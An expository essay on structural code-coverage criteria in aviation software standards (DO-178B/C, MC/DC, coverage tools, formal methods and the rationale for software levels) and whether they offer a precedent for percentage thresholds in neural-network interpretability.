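# Code coverage requirements in safety-critical software as a precedent for interpretability thresholds

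## What it means to cover a program or to explain a network

Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Software engineers use it to judge whether they have tested enough, and safety standards for aircraft and cars call for more thorough coverage as the harm from a failure grows. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field, in which researchers study the internals of trained neural networks to try to work out how they compute their outputs. Some of these researchers also grade their explanations with a percentage, such as the share of a model's performance that an explanation accounts for. If a standard can state how much of a program developers must test, could one also state how much of a neural network they must explain?

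That depends on what the two percentages measure. The software percentage has had exact definitions for decades, so it is easier to start there.

### Statements, conditions and decisions

Structural coverage is the share of a program's structure that its tests exercise. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for aviation engineers, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) insist that coverage is a measure and not a way of testing. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, which state what the software is supposed to do. They then run those tests and record which parts of the code ran. Code that never ran indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or behaviour that no requirement asks for.

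Statement coverage, the weakest criterion, requires tests to run every executable statement at least once. Glenford Myers showed how little this guarantees with a two-step program in his 1979 textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*. If a > 1 and b = 0, the program divides x by a. Then, if a = 2 or x > 1, it adds 1 to x. A single test with a = 2, b = 0 and x = 3 runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But if the "and" in the first step should have been "or", the test still passes, because both conditions are true. The test would also miss an error in the second step, such as x > 1 where the programmer meant x > 0, and it never takes the path that leaves x unchanged. Myers called the criterion "so weak that it generally is useless". Hayhurst and colleagues accept it as a bare minimum.

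The stricter criteria concern the program's logic and use two more terms, condition and decision. DO-178B, the 1992 guidance on aircraft software since succeeded by DO-178C, defines both. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of specialists from the American, European and Canadian regulators, discusses them in *What is a "Decision" in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002). A condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator in it, such as "altitude < 500". A decision is a true-or-false expression built from one or more conditions, so "altitude < 500 and gear is up" is a decision with two conditions. If a condition appears twice in a decision, it counts twice.

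Code can contain a decision without branching. The line "A := B or C" contains one, although it only stores a value for later use. CAST defends this broad reading by arguing that a programmer could otherwise move all the logic into such lines and leave almost nothing for the stricter criteria to check.

### Six criteria on one decision

Hayhurst and colleagues compare the criteria using the decision (A or B). TF denotes a test in which A is true and B is false, so the four possible tests are TT, TF, FT and FF.

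Decision coverage requires the tests to make every decision come out both true and false, and to use every entry and exit point of the program. The tests TF and FF satisfy it here. But B is false in both, so they don't show whether B affects the outcome. If the programmer had written A instead of (A or B), the results would be the same.

Condition coverage requires every condition to take both values. For the decision (A or B), the tests TF and FT do that, but the decision is true both times, so they don't test what the program does when it is false. Condition/decision coverage also requires the decision to take both values. The smallest set of tests that meets both requirements is TT and FF. These are poor tests because A and B always change together, so the results would be the same if the decision were A, B or (A and B).

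Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome independently of the others. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) is an early published account of it. For (A or B), the tests TF, FT and FF are enough. Only A changes between TF and FF, and the outcome changes with it. The same holds for B between FT and FF. Engineers call two such tests an independence pair. Aviation guidance calls for MC/DC only in software whose failure could be catastrophic.

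Last comes multiple condition coverage, which simply requires every combination of values, here all four tests.

It is possible to count the functions that a set of tests fails to rule out. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage Criterion*, starts from the number of logical functions that a programmer could have written. Two conditions have four combinations of values, and a function can return true or false for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 functions. A set of m different tests fixes m of the four answers, leaving 2⁴⁻ᵐ functions that fit the results, only one of which is correct. The counts for (A or B) are given below, assuming that statement coverage needs only one test that makes the decision true.

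| Criterion | Tests for (A or B) | Wrong functions that pass the same tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement coverage | TF | 7, among them A alone and "always true" |
| Decision coverage | TF, FF | 3: A; A and not B; exclusive or |
| Condition coverage | TF, FT | 3: always true; not (A and B); exclusive or |
| Condition/decision coverage | TT, FF | 3: A; B; A and B |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | 1: exclusive or |
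| Multiple condition coverage | TT, TF, FT, FF | 0 |

In the MC/DC row, the tests fail to rule out exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. It differs from (A or B) only on TT, the one test that MC/DC does not need here, as Hayhurst and colleagues point out. So code can achieve full MC/DC with a wrong operator, even in a decision this small.

### The price of each criterion

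MC/DC exists because multiple condition coverage requires too many tests. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of values, while MC/DC in its original form needs at least n + 1 tests. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. An exercise in the NASA tutorial uses an expression with 36 inputs and a machine that runs 100 tests per second. Testing every combination would take about 22 years, while the 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

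Such expressions occur, but rarely. Chilenski collected the logical expressions in the software of five pieces of airborne equipment, all of the most critical grade. Of the 20,256 expressions, two had 36 or more conditions. About 81% had a single condition, for which decision coverage and MC/DC require the same two tests, so MC/DC can add to decision coverage only in the remaining fifth.

The n + 1 figure applies to unique-cause MC/DC, in which only one condition may change within an independence pair. This requirement cannot be satisfied when a condition is repeated. In (A and B) or (A and C), the second A cannot change while the first stays fixed. A later form, masking MC/DC, is more permissive. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) explains that a condition is masked when changing it alone would not change the outcome, and that masked conditions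 may vary within a pair. Chilenski showed that this lowers the theoretical minimum to 2√n, rounded up, which reduces the number of tests from 11 to 7 for ten conditions and from 77 to 18 for seventy-six. In practice the saving was small, because most of the real expressions Chilenski analysed, which had up to six conditions, still needed n + 1 tests.

The score also depends on how the programmer splits the logic across statements. Hayhurst and colleagues compare the two lines "A := B or C" and "E := A and D" with the single line "E := (B or C) and D", which computes the same E. With inputs listed in the order B, C, D, the tests TFT, FTF and FFT achieve full MC/DC on the two-line version but not on the single line, because C is true in only one test, and in that test D is false, so E is false regardless of C.

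### Weights, activations, features and loss

A neural network has hardly any statements or decisions of this kind. The program that runs it is short and repetitive, and almost everything of interest is in the numbers it operates on.

Most of those numbers are weights. A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers, and each connection between two neurons has a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) uses a small example with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output, for a total of 37 nodes and 336 weights. Large language models have billions of weights. An automatic training procedure, not an engineer, sets these values by adjusting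 them step by step on examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

An activation is the value a neuron outputs for a particular input. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input, much as a program's text stays the same while its variables change at run time. Researchers treat a layer's activations as one point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

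A feature is a direction or unit in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons that stand for a single concept. Under the survey's definition, a feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and turning the feature up or down must change what the model does. A feature that meets both conditions may still not be the model's only representation of the concept. For example, one direction may be enough to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, while other parts of the model also represent refusal.

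Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are, and training is the process of lowering it. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text by giving each candidate a probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the candidate that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Interpretability researchers can use loss to score an explanation of part of a model by replacing that part with the computation the explanation describes and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

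### Executed and explained

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests executed, while an interpretability threshold would measure how much of a network researchers have explained. The comparison between the two fields depends on this difference, which is easy to miss because both use the word "coverage".

A machine can log a program's execution without anyone having to understand the program. Kvalsvik added MC/DC measurement to GCC, a widely used compiler, by having it insert a few instructions around each condition. These instructions set one bit once the condition has been true and affected the outcome, and another once it has been false and affected the outcome. Coverage is complete when all the bits are set.

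A reader would learn almost nothing about a network from the same kind of log. In a dense network, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, any input sends the calculation through every weight, so one arbitrary test on the example with 336 weights would achieve the equivalent of full statement coverage. Finer counts exist, such as the share of neurons that some test activates above a set value, but they still measure what happened during the tests rather than what anyone understood.

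Merry and colleagues count a part of a model as covered only when someone has stated what it does and supplied evidence that their audience accepts. They call the result "structural coverage", a phrase that aviation engineers use for a different quantity. They argue that covering each part is not enough, and also require an explanation of how the parts combine. In a regression with 10,000 variables, for example, it is trivial to explain what each coefficient does, but a reader could have the full list and still not understand the model.

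Software coverage involves more than recording which code has run, though. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an official clarification of DO-178B under which code counts as exercised only if engineers have also compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. Somebody therefore has to write down what the code is for before anyone measures coverage. Learned weights come with no such document. An interpretability threshold would have to establish the understanding that software engineers largely have before they measure coverage, which seems much harder to do with a percentage.

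Explanations also face the problem of untried inputs, since researchers check them on a sample of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that an account of a model's average behaviour may miss an internal pathway that becomes active only on unusual or adversarial prompts. An explanation with a high percentage could then leave out the part that matters for safety. Merry and colleagues are similarly wary of figures like "90% explained", because it is hard to know in advance which part of a model is the most important to explain. The software criteria largely avoid this difficulty because each requires full coverage of statements, decisions or conditions, and the stricter criteria change what engineers count rather than the percentage they must reach.

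## Coverage objectives for aircraft software under DO-178C

In a system safety assessment, engineers work out what could happen if an aircraft function failed or misbehaved, and they place each failure condition in one of five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor, or no effect on safety. The worst failure condition that a piece of software could cause or contribute to determines its software level. The levels run from A, for catastrophic failures, to E, for failures with no effect on safety.

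The level determines which DO-178C objectives the developer has to meet. DO-178C replaced DO-178B at the end of 2011, and developers use it to obtain approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its counterparts elsewhere. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a conference presentation, counts 66 objectives at Level A in DO-178B. Only a handful of them concern coverage. No objectives apply at Level E. The presentation also says DO-178B is not a safety standard, because it takes the system's requirements, including the safety requirements, as given and deals with whether the software implements them correctly. A program could therefore meet every objective and still do the wrong thing if the requirements were wrong.

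The coverage objectives are in Table A-7 of the document's annex.

| Objective | Software levels |
| --- | --- |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| Tests achieve statement coverage | A, B, C |
| Tests achieve decision coverage | A, B |
| Tests achieve MC/DC | A |
| Tests cover the data and control coupling between components | A, B, C |
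| Engineers verify machine code that they cannot trace to the source code | A |

High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. Components are coupled when they depend on each other, either by sharing data or by calling one another.

Level D has no structural coverage objective. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that developers no longer have to submit Level D source code as evidence, which makes it easier to use off-the-shelf products whose vendors keep their code private. However, Level D developers must still be able to regenerate their software, which they can hardly do without the source code.

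### Why the tests must come from the requirements

Developers cannot meet the structural objectives by reading the code and writing a test for each line. This was less clear in DO-178A, the version before DO-178B, which required structural testing without defining it. DO-178B dropped the term, and its official clarifications, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote at length, explain why.

A tester who writes tests from the code cannot discover that the programmer forgot a requirement, because nothing in the code prompts a test for it. The tester also tends to take the code's actual output as the expected result, so a test can pass despite a simple coding error. At best, such tests confirm that the object code and the processor execute the source code correctly.

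Writing tests just to achieve coverage can also produce poor tests. Suppose the software must set an output to true when the altitude is above 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 make the condition false and then true, which is full MC/DC for this decision. They would still pass if the programmer had mistyped the threshold as 250 or 25,000. An engineer working from the requirement would test 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, and would achieve the same coverage.

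DO-178C explicitly allows only requirements-based tests to count towards structural coverage. Pothon notes that the same rule applies to robustness tests, which give the software abnormal inputs. Some developers had treated these as a separate kind of test that needed no requirement.

### Looking for functions that nobody asked for

Engineers check separately that every requirement has a test. The clarifications give three purposes for also measuring code coverage: to provide evidence that engineers verified the code's structure to the degree its level requires, to establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were, and to support the claim that the software contains no unintended function, meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies.

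DO-178B added structural coverage to find code that no requirement calls for. Nobody writes a test for such code, so it could go through all of testing without running once, and then run in flight. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007) describes the requirements and the implementation as two overlapping areas. The part of the requirements outside the implementation is what the programmer left out, and checking the program against its requirements will generally find it. That check will generally miss the part of the implementation outside the requirements, where the program does something nobody specified, but structural coverage will generally find it.

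If the tests show that every intended function works, and the same tests also reach and adequately exercise all of the code, the code is unlikely to contain an unintended function. The clarification rightly claims only "a greater level of confidence", because unwanted behaviour can come from the same lines as intended behaviour. In the altitude example, the line with the mistyped threshold runs in every test, and coverage is complete whether the programmer typed 250 or 2,500.

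Measuring coverage of the code is also necessary because someone who writes tests from the requirements can't foresee how a programmer will implement them. For instance, to detect a red stop light, one programmer might read the red lamp directly, while another might check that the green and yellow lamps are both off. The two versions give the same result as long as exactly one lamp is lit. But the second contains a decision with two conditions, so MC/DC requires three tests for it but only two for the first.

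### What engineers do about a gap

When the tests leave part of the code unexercised, engineers have to find out why, and what they do next depends on the cause.

A coverage gap often means that a test is missing. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* gives the example of a programmer who writes exclusive or as (A or B) and not (A and B). The tests TT, TF and FT all pass, and they would achieve MC/DC on a single exclusive-or operator, but in the longer version none of them makes the "or" false. The engineers therefore add the test FF and take its expected result from the requirement.

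In other cases the code is fine but a requirement is missing. This happens easily because programmers have to settle details that the top-level requirements leave open. Engineers are supposed to record these details as "derived requirements", and any they forget to record will probably have no test. They fix the omission by adding the missing requirements and writing tests for them.

Engineers remove dead code, which is code that cannot run and is in the program by mistake. DO-178C extended this rule to "extraneous code", which Pothon describes as any code that results from an error, whether or not it can run. Developers may leave extraneous code in the source only if they show that it is absent from the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

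Deactivated code, by contrast, is included on purpose and implements requirements, but the developers do not intend it to run in a particular aircraft, perhaps because it serves equipment that the aircraft lacks. It can stay, but the developers must declare it in their plans, build in a mechanism that prevents accidental activation, and develop it in the same way as the rest of the software. If they never intend the code to run in any configuration, they may develop it to a lower level or verify it less thoroughly.

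A coverage figure such as 90% is not enough by itself at any level. Hayhurst and colleagues advise reviewers to expect an explanation of exactly which code the tests did not exercise, and why. Tests of some code, such as code that repeatedly checks the state of a piece of hardware, will predictably fall short of 100%. For that code, developers have to supply a documented analysis instead.

### A gap that led to a coding error

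A coverage gap can also point to a mistake in the code. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means exclusive or. The engineers have already accepted four tests as adequate. The programmer types B instead of A, so the code computes B and (B xor C).

| Test | A | B | C | Required result | Result from the faulty code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
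| 1 | F | F | T | F | F |
| 2 | T | F | F | F | F |
| 3 | T | T | F | T | T |
| 4 | T | T | T | F | F |

All four tests pass, so only the coverage analysis gives any sign of an error. In tests 1 and 2, B is false, which makes the whole decision false regardless of the exclusive or, so those tests do not count as exercising it. B is true in both remaining tests, but MC/DC also needs a test of the exclusive or with B false.

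The engineer goes back to the requirement to write the missing test. With A true, B false and C true, the requirement gives true and the code gives false, which exposes the error. An engineer who had worked out the expected result from the code would have written "false" and missed the error. No test could have supplied the missing coverage for the faulty version, because its exclusive or affects the result only when B is true.

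The team corrects the line and reruns the tests under its procedures for code changes. The original four tests now achieve full MC/DC, as they would have from the start if the programmer had typed A.

### Two long disputes about MC/DC

In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents said the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet, and 74% said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive.

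Part of the difficulty was that DO-178B's definition of MC/DC covered only the unique-cause form, which is impossible to achieve when a condition appears twice in a decision. Some developers could comply only by banning such decisions from their code.

In a position paper that Hayhurst and colleagues reprint, CAST, the regulators' software group, recommended accepting masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change if they do not affect the outcome. For example, one test of the decision (A or B) and (C or D) makes only D true. Under the unique-cause rule, this test can show the effect of A only when paired with the test that makes just A and D true. Masking also allows pairing it with the test that makes just A and C true, or the one that makes just A, C and D true, because (C or D) stays true throughout.

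CAST argued that both forms of MC/DC guarantee the same minimum tests for each logical operator, so both serve the purpose of the objective. It warned against choosing between them by how many errors they catch, since the objective is meant to judge whether the tests are adequate. DO-178C, published almost twenty years after DO-178B, later added masking to the definition of MC/DC. Pothon considers the new definition unclear, noting that the committee had to revise a separate discussion paper to explain it.

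The other dispute was about which version of the program to measure. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. One source statement can become several instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite software-testing author Boris Beizer's estimate that tests covering 100% of the source statements might cover 75% or less of the object code.

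DO-178B allowed developers to measure coverage on source code at all three levels with structural coverage objectives. At Level A, they also had to verify any object code they could not trace to the source. Some developers took this to mean that they had to achieve MC/DC on object code, which was never the intention. DO-178C allows developers to measure coverage on either source or object code and lists the extra verification separately in Table A-7. It also extends that verification beyond the compiler to other tools that help produce the final program.

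Some tools count branches in the object code and treat full branch coverage as equivalent to MC/DC. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007), a report for the FAA, shows why this can be wrong. Its example is the decision (A and B) or C, in a program that stops evaluating a decision as soon as the outcome is certain. MC/DC needs at least four tests, but three can take every branch in both directions. For example, the tests FFF, TFT and TTT (the values of A, B and C in order) do so, but they do not show that B affects the outcome, and their results would be the same if the programmer had written "not B" by mistake.

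Chilenski and Kurtz also asked whether either version is better at revealing missing or unwanted functions. They listed all 32 ways a function can be present in or absent from the high-level requirements, the design, the source code, the object code and the final executable. Thirty of these combinations point to a possible error. Measuring the source code, the object code and the executable each has an advantage in a different four of the 30, and none has an advantage in the other 18. They concluded that the three are equivalent in theory "because each is incomplete", and that in practice the choice depends on the programming language and the tools.

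### Three tools, three sets of errors

Engineers generally measure coverage with software tools, many of which insert extra instructions into the program, so they usually run the same tests on the unmodified program as well and compare the results. Hardware monitors don't modify the program, but they can record an instruction as executed when it wasn't, because a modern processor may fetch an instruction without executing it.

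Before relying on a tool whose output nobody checks, developers must qualify it by showing that it is at least as trustworthy as the manual process it replaces. Under DO-178B, a coverage tool qualified by meeting its stated operational requirements. Qualification on that basis offers little protection if the people who wrote or approved those requirements misunderstood MC/DC.

Santhanam and colleagues investigated how well coverage tools worked. They identified 31 tools on the market and ten unsettled questions about what the tools should measure, some of them basic. One was whether a declaration that initializes a variable counts as a statement. Another was whether decision coverage applies to every true-or-false expression, as the regulators hold, or only to those that make the program branch, as software engineers outside aviation often assume. Santhanam and colleagues could not agree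 among themselves on how to treat decisions that stop evaluating early.

They then wrote 165 tests in the programming language Ada and ran most of them on three tools, two commercial and one that Boeing had developed for its own use. In most of the tests, they knew whether the code had been covered, so they could check whether the tool reported it correctly. They used the rest only to determine which variant of MC/DC a tool applied.

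| Tool | Statement coverage tests passed | Decision coverage tests passed | MC/DC tests passed | Coverage reported where there was none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 22 of 27 | 14 of 23 | 84 of 108 | 13 |
| Y | 22 of 27 | 3 of 23 | 50 of 96 | 15 |
| Z | 22 of 27 | 18 of 23 | 82 of 106 | 24 |

The last column matters most for safety, because a tool that reports coverage where there is none hides gaps that engineers are supposed to investigate. Most of those errors fell outside the limitations that the vendors had documented. Tool Y also crashed in 18 tests. The tests were chosen because they were expected to cause trouble, so the table does not show how often the tools go wrong on ordinary code. Still, two teams could run the same tests on the same program and report different coverage, fifteen years after DO-178B had defined the criteria.

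### When proof replaces testing

Engineers can also verify software with formal methods. They state requirements mathematically and use tools to prove that the software satisfies them for every input, not only the tested ones. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out when such proofs can replace tests. NASA's *DO 333 case studies* apply three kinds of formal method to a two-channel flight guidance system. Theorem proving derives a property by logical steps, model checking searches every state of a model, and abstract interpretation calculates limits on what a program can do.

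Structural coverage has no obvious meaning for a proof, since there are no test runs to measure. The concern about unintended functions remains, though, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. DO-333 therefore sets four alternative objectives:

- The analysis covers each requirement completely, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it.
- The set of requirements is complete, so that it specifies an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output.
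- Engineers have looked for unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs, such as a rudder command that varies with the cabin temperature.
- Engineers have looked for extraneous and deactivated code.

The second objective requires showing that the requirements deal with every situation. Structural coverage never required this and cannot establish it, though it can reveal code that has no corresponding requirement.

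Under the draft described in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, conventional structural coverage still applied if developers used any testing to show that the executable code complied with its requirements, so they could not choose whichever set of objectives was easier.

Aircraft run object code, so developers who want a proof about source code to count for the executable program must also show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. An article in Military Embedded Systems describes a detailed process for meeting this requirement and the alternative coverage objectives with SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. According to the article, a major obstacle to using proof in certification is that the industry has not generally agreed on how to apply DO-333.

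## How the aviation levels were justified

DO-178C pairs each coverage criterion with a software level but contains almost no explanation of the pairing. Anyone who cites aviation as a precedent for interpretability thresholds assumes that the committees behind the standard had good reasons for that pairing. Some of their reasons are on record, and researchers have tried to reconstruct the rest.

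### From best practice to five levels

Engineers at first treated aircraft software as an accessory to mechanical and analogue systems. They attributed failures to components and used statistical tests to establish each component's reliability. Drawing on an earlier history by Johnson, Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that by the late 1970s, certification work had shown that software was complex enough for design errors to be a concern. A design error is present in every copy from the first day, unlike wear in a mechanical part.

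The original DO-178, published in 1982, collected the industry's best practices. It divided systems into critical, essential and non-essential, and allowed the rigour of software development to vary with the severity of a failure. Developers complied by meeting its intent. DO-178A followed in 1985 with three software levels and more specific techniques. Disputes soon arose over which documents developers had to submit and how much effort certification required. Johnson adds that people generally did not understand why the requirements existed.

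DO-178B was a complete rewrite, begun in 1989 and published in December 1992. One motive was to make the industry less dependent on the few experts who knew how to certify software. It introduced MC/DC and the five levels from A to E. Level A differed from Level B only in having MC/DC as an additional objective and in its rules on who had to be independent of the development team.

The DO-178C committee met from 2005 to 2011, with instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B unless changes in technology or practice required otherwise. It kept the pairing of coverage criteria with software levels, so developers still work to a scheme from 1992.

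### The official reasons

DO-248C, a companion to DO-178C, has a short section on the rationale for the standard. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (Holloway, 2012) quotes its remarks on coverage. The explanation for Level C is that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory". For Level B, the committee considered decision coverage "sufficient to address the increase in the associated hazard category".

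Both remarks state a decision but give no reason for it. Holloway, a NASA researcher who thinks well of the standard, finds that they add little to the intuition behind the levels, which is that running more of the code should justify more confidence that no errors remain.

The explanation for MC/DC is fuller. Engineers on three aircraft programmes had applied an approach from hardware logic testing to software. In this approach, tests show that each term in a logical expression can affect the result. The DO-178B committee wanted developers to explore all the logic in Level A software but recognised that testing every combination of conditions was impractical, so it chose MC/DC as a compromise.

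This explains why the committee did not demand multiple condition coverage at Level A, but not why Level B software does not need MC/DC. The quoted passage also gives no results from the three programmes, so a reader cannot judge how well the approach had worked.

### Why no level has a failure rate

The levels would be easier to defend if each one corresponded to a measured failure rate. For aircraft systems, regulators require more severe failures to be less probable. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers have commonly translated such requirements into a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours.

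The software levels have no such rates attached, because developers could not show by testing that they had achieved them. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long the testing would take. Suppose a program fails on each input with a small, constant probability p, and receives K inputs per hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is

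1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ

The failure rate is therefore Kp per hour, and the average time to the first failure is 1/(Kp) hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Testing several copies at once shortens the time needed, but not by enough.

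| Copies on test | Expected time until one fails |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Even these figures are optimistic, because a single failure is weak evidence about a rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a team would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

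Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. In their analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure gives an even chance of another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of another billion. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that combining them would still not be enough to demonstrate the required reliability.

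One shortcut Butler and Finelli examined is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix it. In an experiment they cite, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, a system taking ten inputs per second would need 23 fixes to meet the ten-hour requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

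The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing also cannot show that failures are independent at the rates aviation needs, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

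The calculation is more favourable for programs that seldom receive an input. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the ten-billion-hour requirement takes about 1.3 years of testing. Flight control systems, however, receive around ten or more inputs per second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and developers who only follow the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

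Certifiers thus rely on objectives such as coverage in place of a measurement that they cannot make. Rushby proposes an explanation of how this could work. Let q be the probability, judged from the development and verification work, that the software has no faults at all. Let f be the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

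q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

This never falls below q, however many flights there are. Flight tests can then justify the first six months of service with a small fleet, and those six months can justify the next six with a larger one. On this account, coverage helps by raising q. But Rushby gives no figure for how much more MC/DC raises it than decision coverage does, so the formula supports the general approach to certification but not any particular level.

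### Reconstructing the missing argument

In 2012, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration began a project to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Holloway and Graydon (2018) present the result in *Explicate ’78* as an assurance case, an explicit argument that links evidence to a claim about a system. They kept to the standard's wording where possible, avoided guessing at reasons, and evaluated the argument only after they had finished it.

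At Level D, the main argument has two premises: the high-level requirements properly refine what the aircraft system needs from the software, and the executable program satisfies those requirements. If both hold, the software is correct. It is also safe if the separate safety assessment has put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If that assessment mistakenly assigns Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, developers can meet every objective and still be more likely to miss a critical error than they would be at the correct level.

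Holloway and Graydon place structural coverage outside this main argument, in a confidence argument about how far to trust the main argument's evidence. Coverage belongs there, Holloway explains in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, because a program may implement its requirements correctly even if the tests never ran some of its statements. Covering those statements does not make the program correct, but it justifies more confidence that it is. In an early classification of the 71 objectives at Level A, Holloway assigned 36 to the confidence argument, 21 to the main argument, and 14 to the background of either. In that classification, all the differences between Levels A and B were matters of confidence.

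An argument also needs a step that explains why its evidence is enough. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C and its supporting material usually lacked one, so they had to fill the gaps with statements that amount to "this is sufficient for Level D software". Their reconstruction doesn't explain why Level C needs more evidence for a conclusion that already counts as established at Level D. They say the answer depends on the details of each project.

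They could have supplied their own reasons, but they expected every reader to dispute those reasons. When the DO-178C committee tried to write a comprehensive rationale, its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. They agreed much less about why, and less still about why an objective belonged at a particular level. This is strong evidence that the levels came from negotiation and experience rather than a shared theory of how much coverage each hazard requires.

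The missing reasons cause practical problems. DO-178B lets developers use alternative methods if they can explain how those methods meet the safety objectives. Rushby points out that this is difficult when the standard does not explain its own methods. Holloway adds that it is hard to predict whether past success will continue without knowing what caused it. Knight and Rowanhill (2016), in *The Indispensable Role of Rationale in Safety Standards*, therefore call for "rationalized" standards, which would state the intended property, give guidance for achieving it, and explain why following the guidance should produce that property.

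### Order, match and cut-off

Whether the levels are principled depends on which part of the scheme one considers: the order of the criteria, the matching of stricter criteria to worse hazards, or the placement of the lines between levels.

The order of the criteria has a logical basis, because a set of tests that meets a stricter criterion also meets the weaker ones. Tests that achieve MC/DC also achieve decision coverage by definition. In ordinary code, tests that take every decision both ways and use every entry point also run every reachable statement. This ranks the criteria only by how much they demand, and experiments are needed to measure how many more faults the stricter tests find.

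Applying stricter criteria to worse hazards is sensible when money and time are limited, but Rushby sees a difficulty in any graded scheme. If a sound argument requires the Level A evidence, it is unclear how the argument can remain sound with less. Removing a necessary claim makes the argument incomplete. Weakening the evidence for a claim preserves the argument's structure but lowers confidence in its conclusion.

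Rushby's rough calculation suggests spreading any reduction in confidence evenly across an argument's claims. If an argument rests on ten independent claims, each 99% probable, its conclusion is about 90% probable. Lowering one claim to 50% reduces this to 46%, while lowering all ten to 95% reduces it only to 60%. Rushby acknowledges that some claims may matter more than others. Since the committee never estimated how much confidence each criterion provides, no one can say whether replacing MC/DC with decision coverage at Level B is a small reduction or a large one.

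The cut-offs have the weakest support, since the official rationale gives a reason only for where Level A stops. The 100% figure is easier to defend, because with any lower figure someone would have to decide which code the tests could safely leave out. Aviation engineers make that decision separately for each gap in coverage, and either explain the gap or close it.

### What the safety record can show

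Defenders of the standard often appeal to experience. Holloway wrote in 2012 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error. Software had also made flying safer. Ground-proximity warning systems, for example, had nearly eliminated accidents in which crews flew working aircraft into terrain. In 2015, Rushby made a similar claim about serious incidents, but made an exception for those caused by faulty requirements, which are outside the scope of DO-178C.

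Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. The software behaved as specified, so stricter structural coverage would probably not have exposed the problem.

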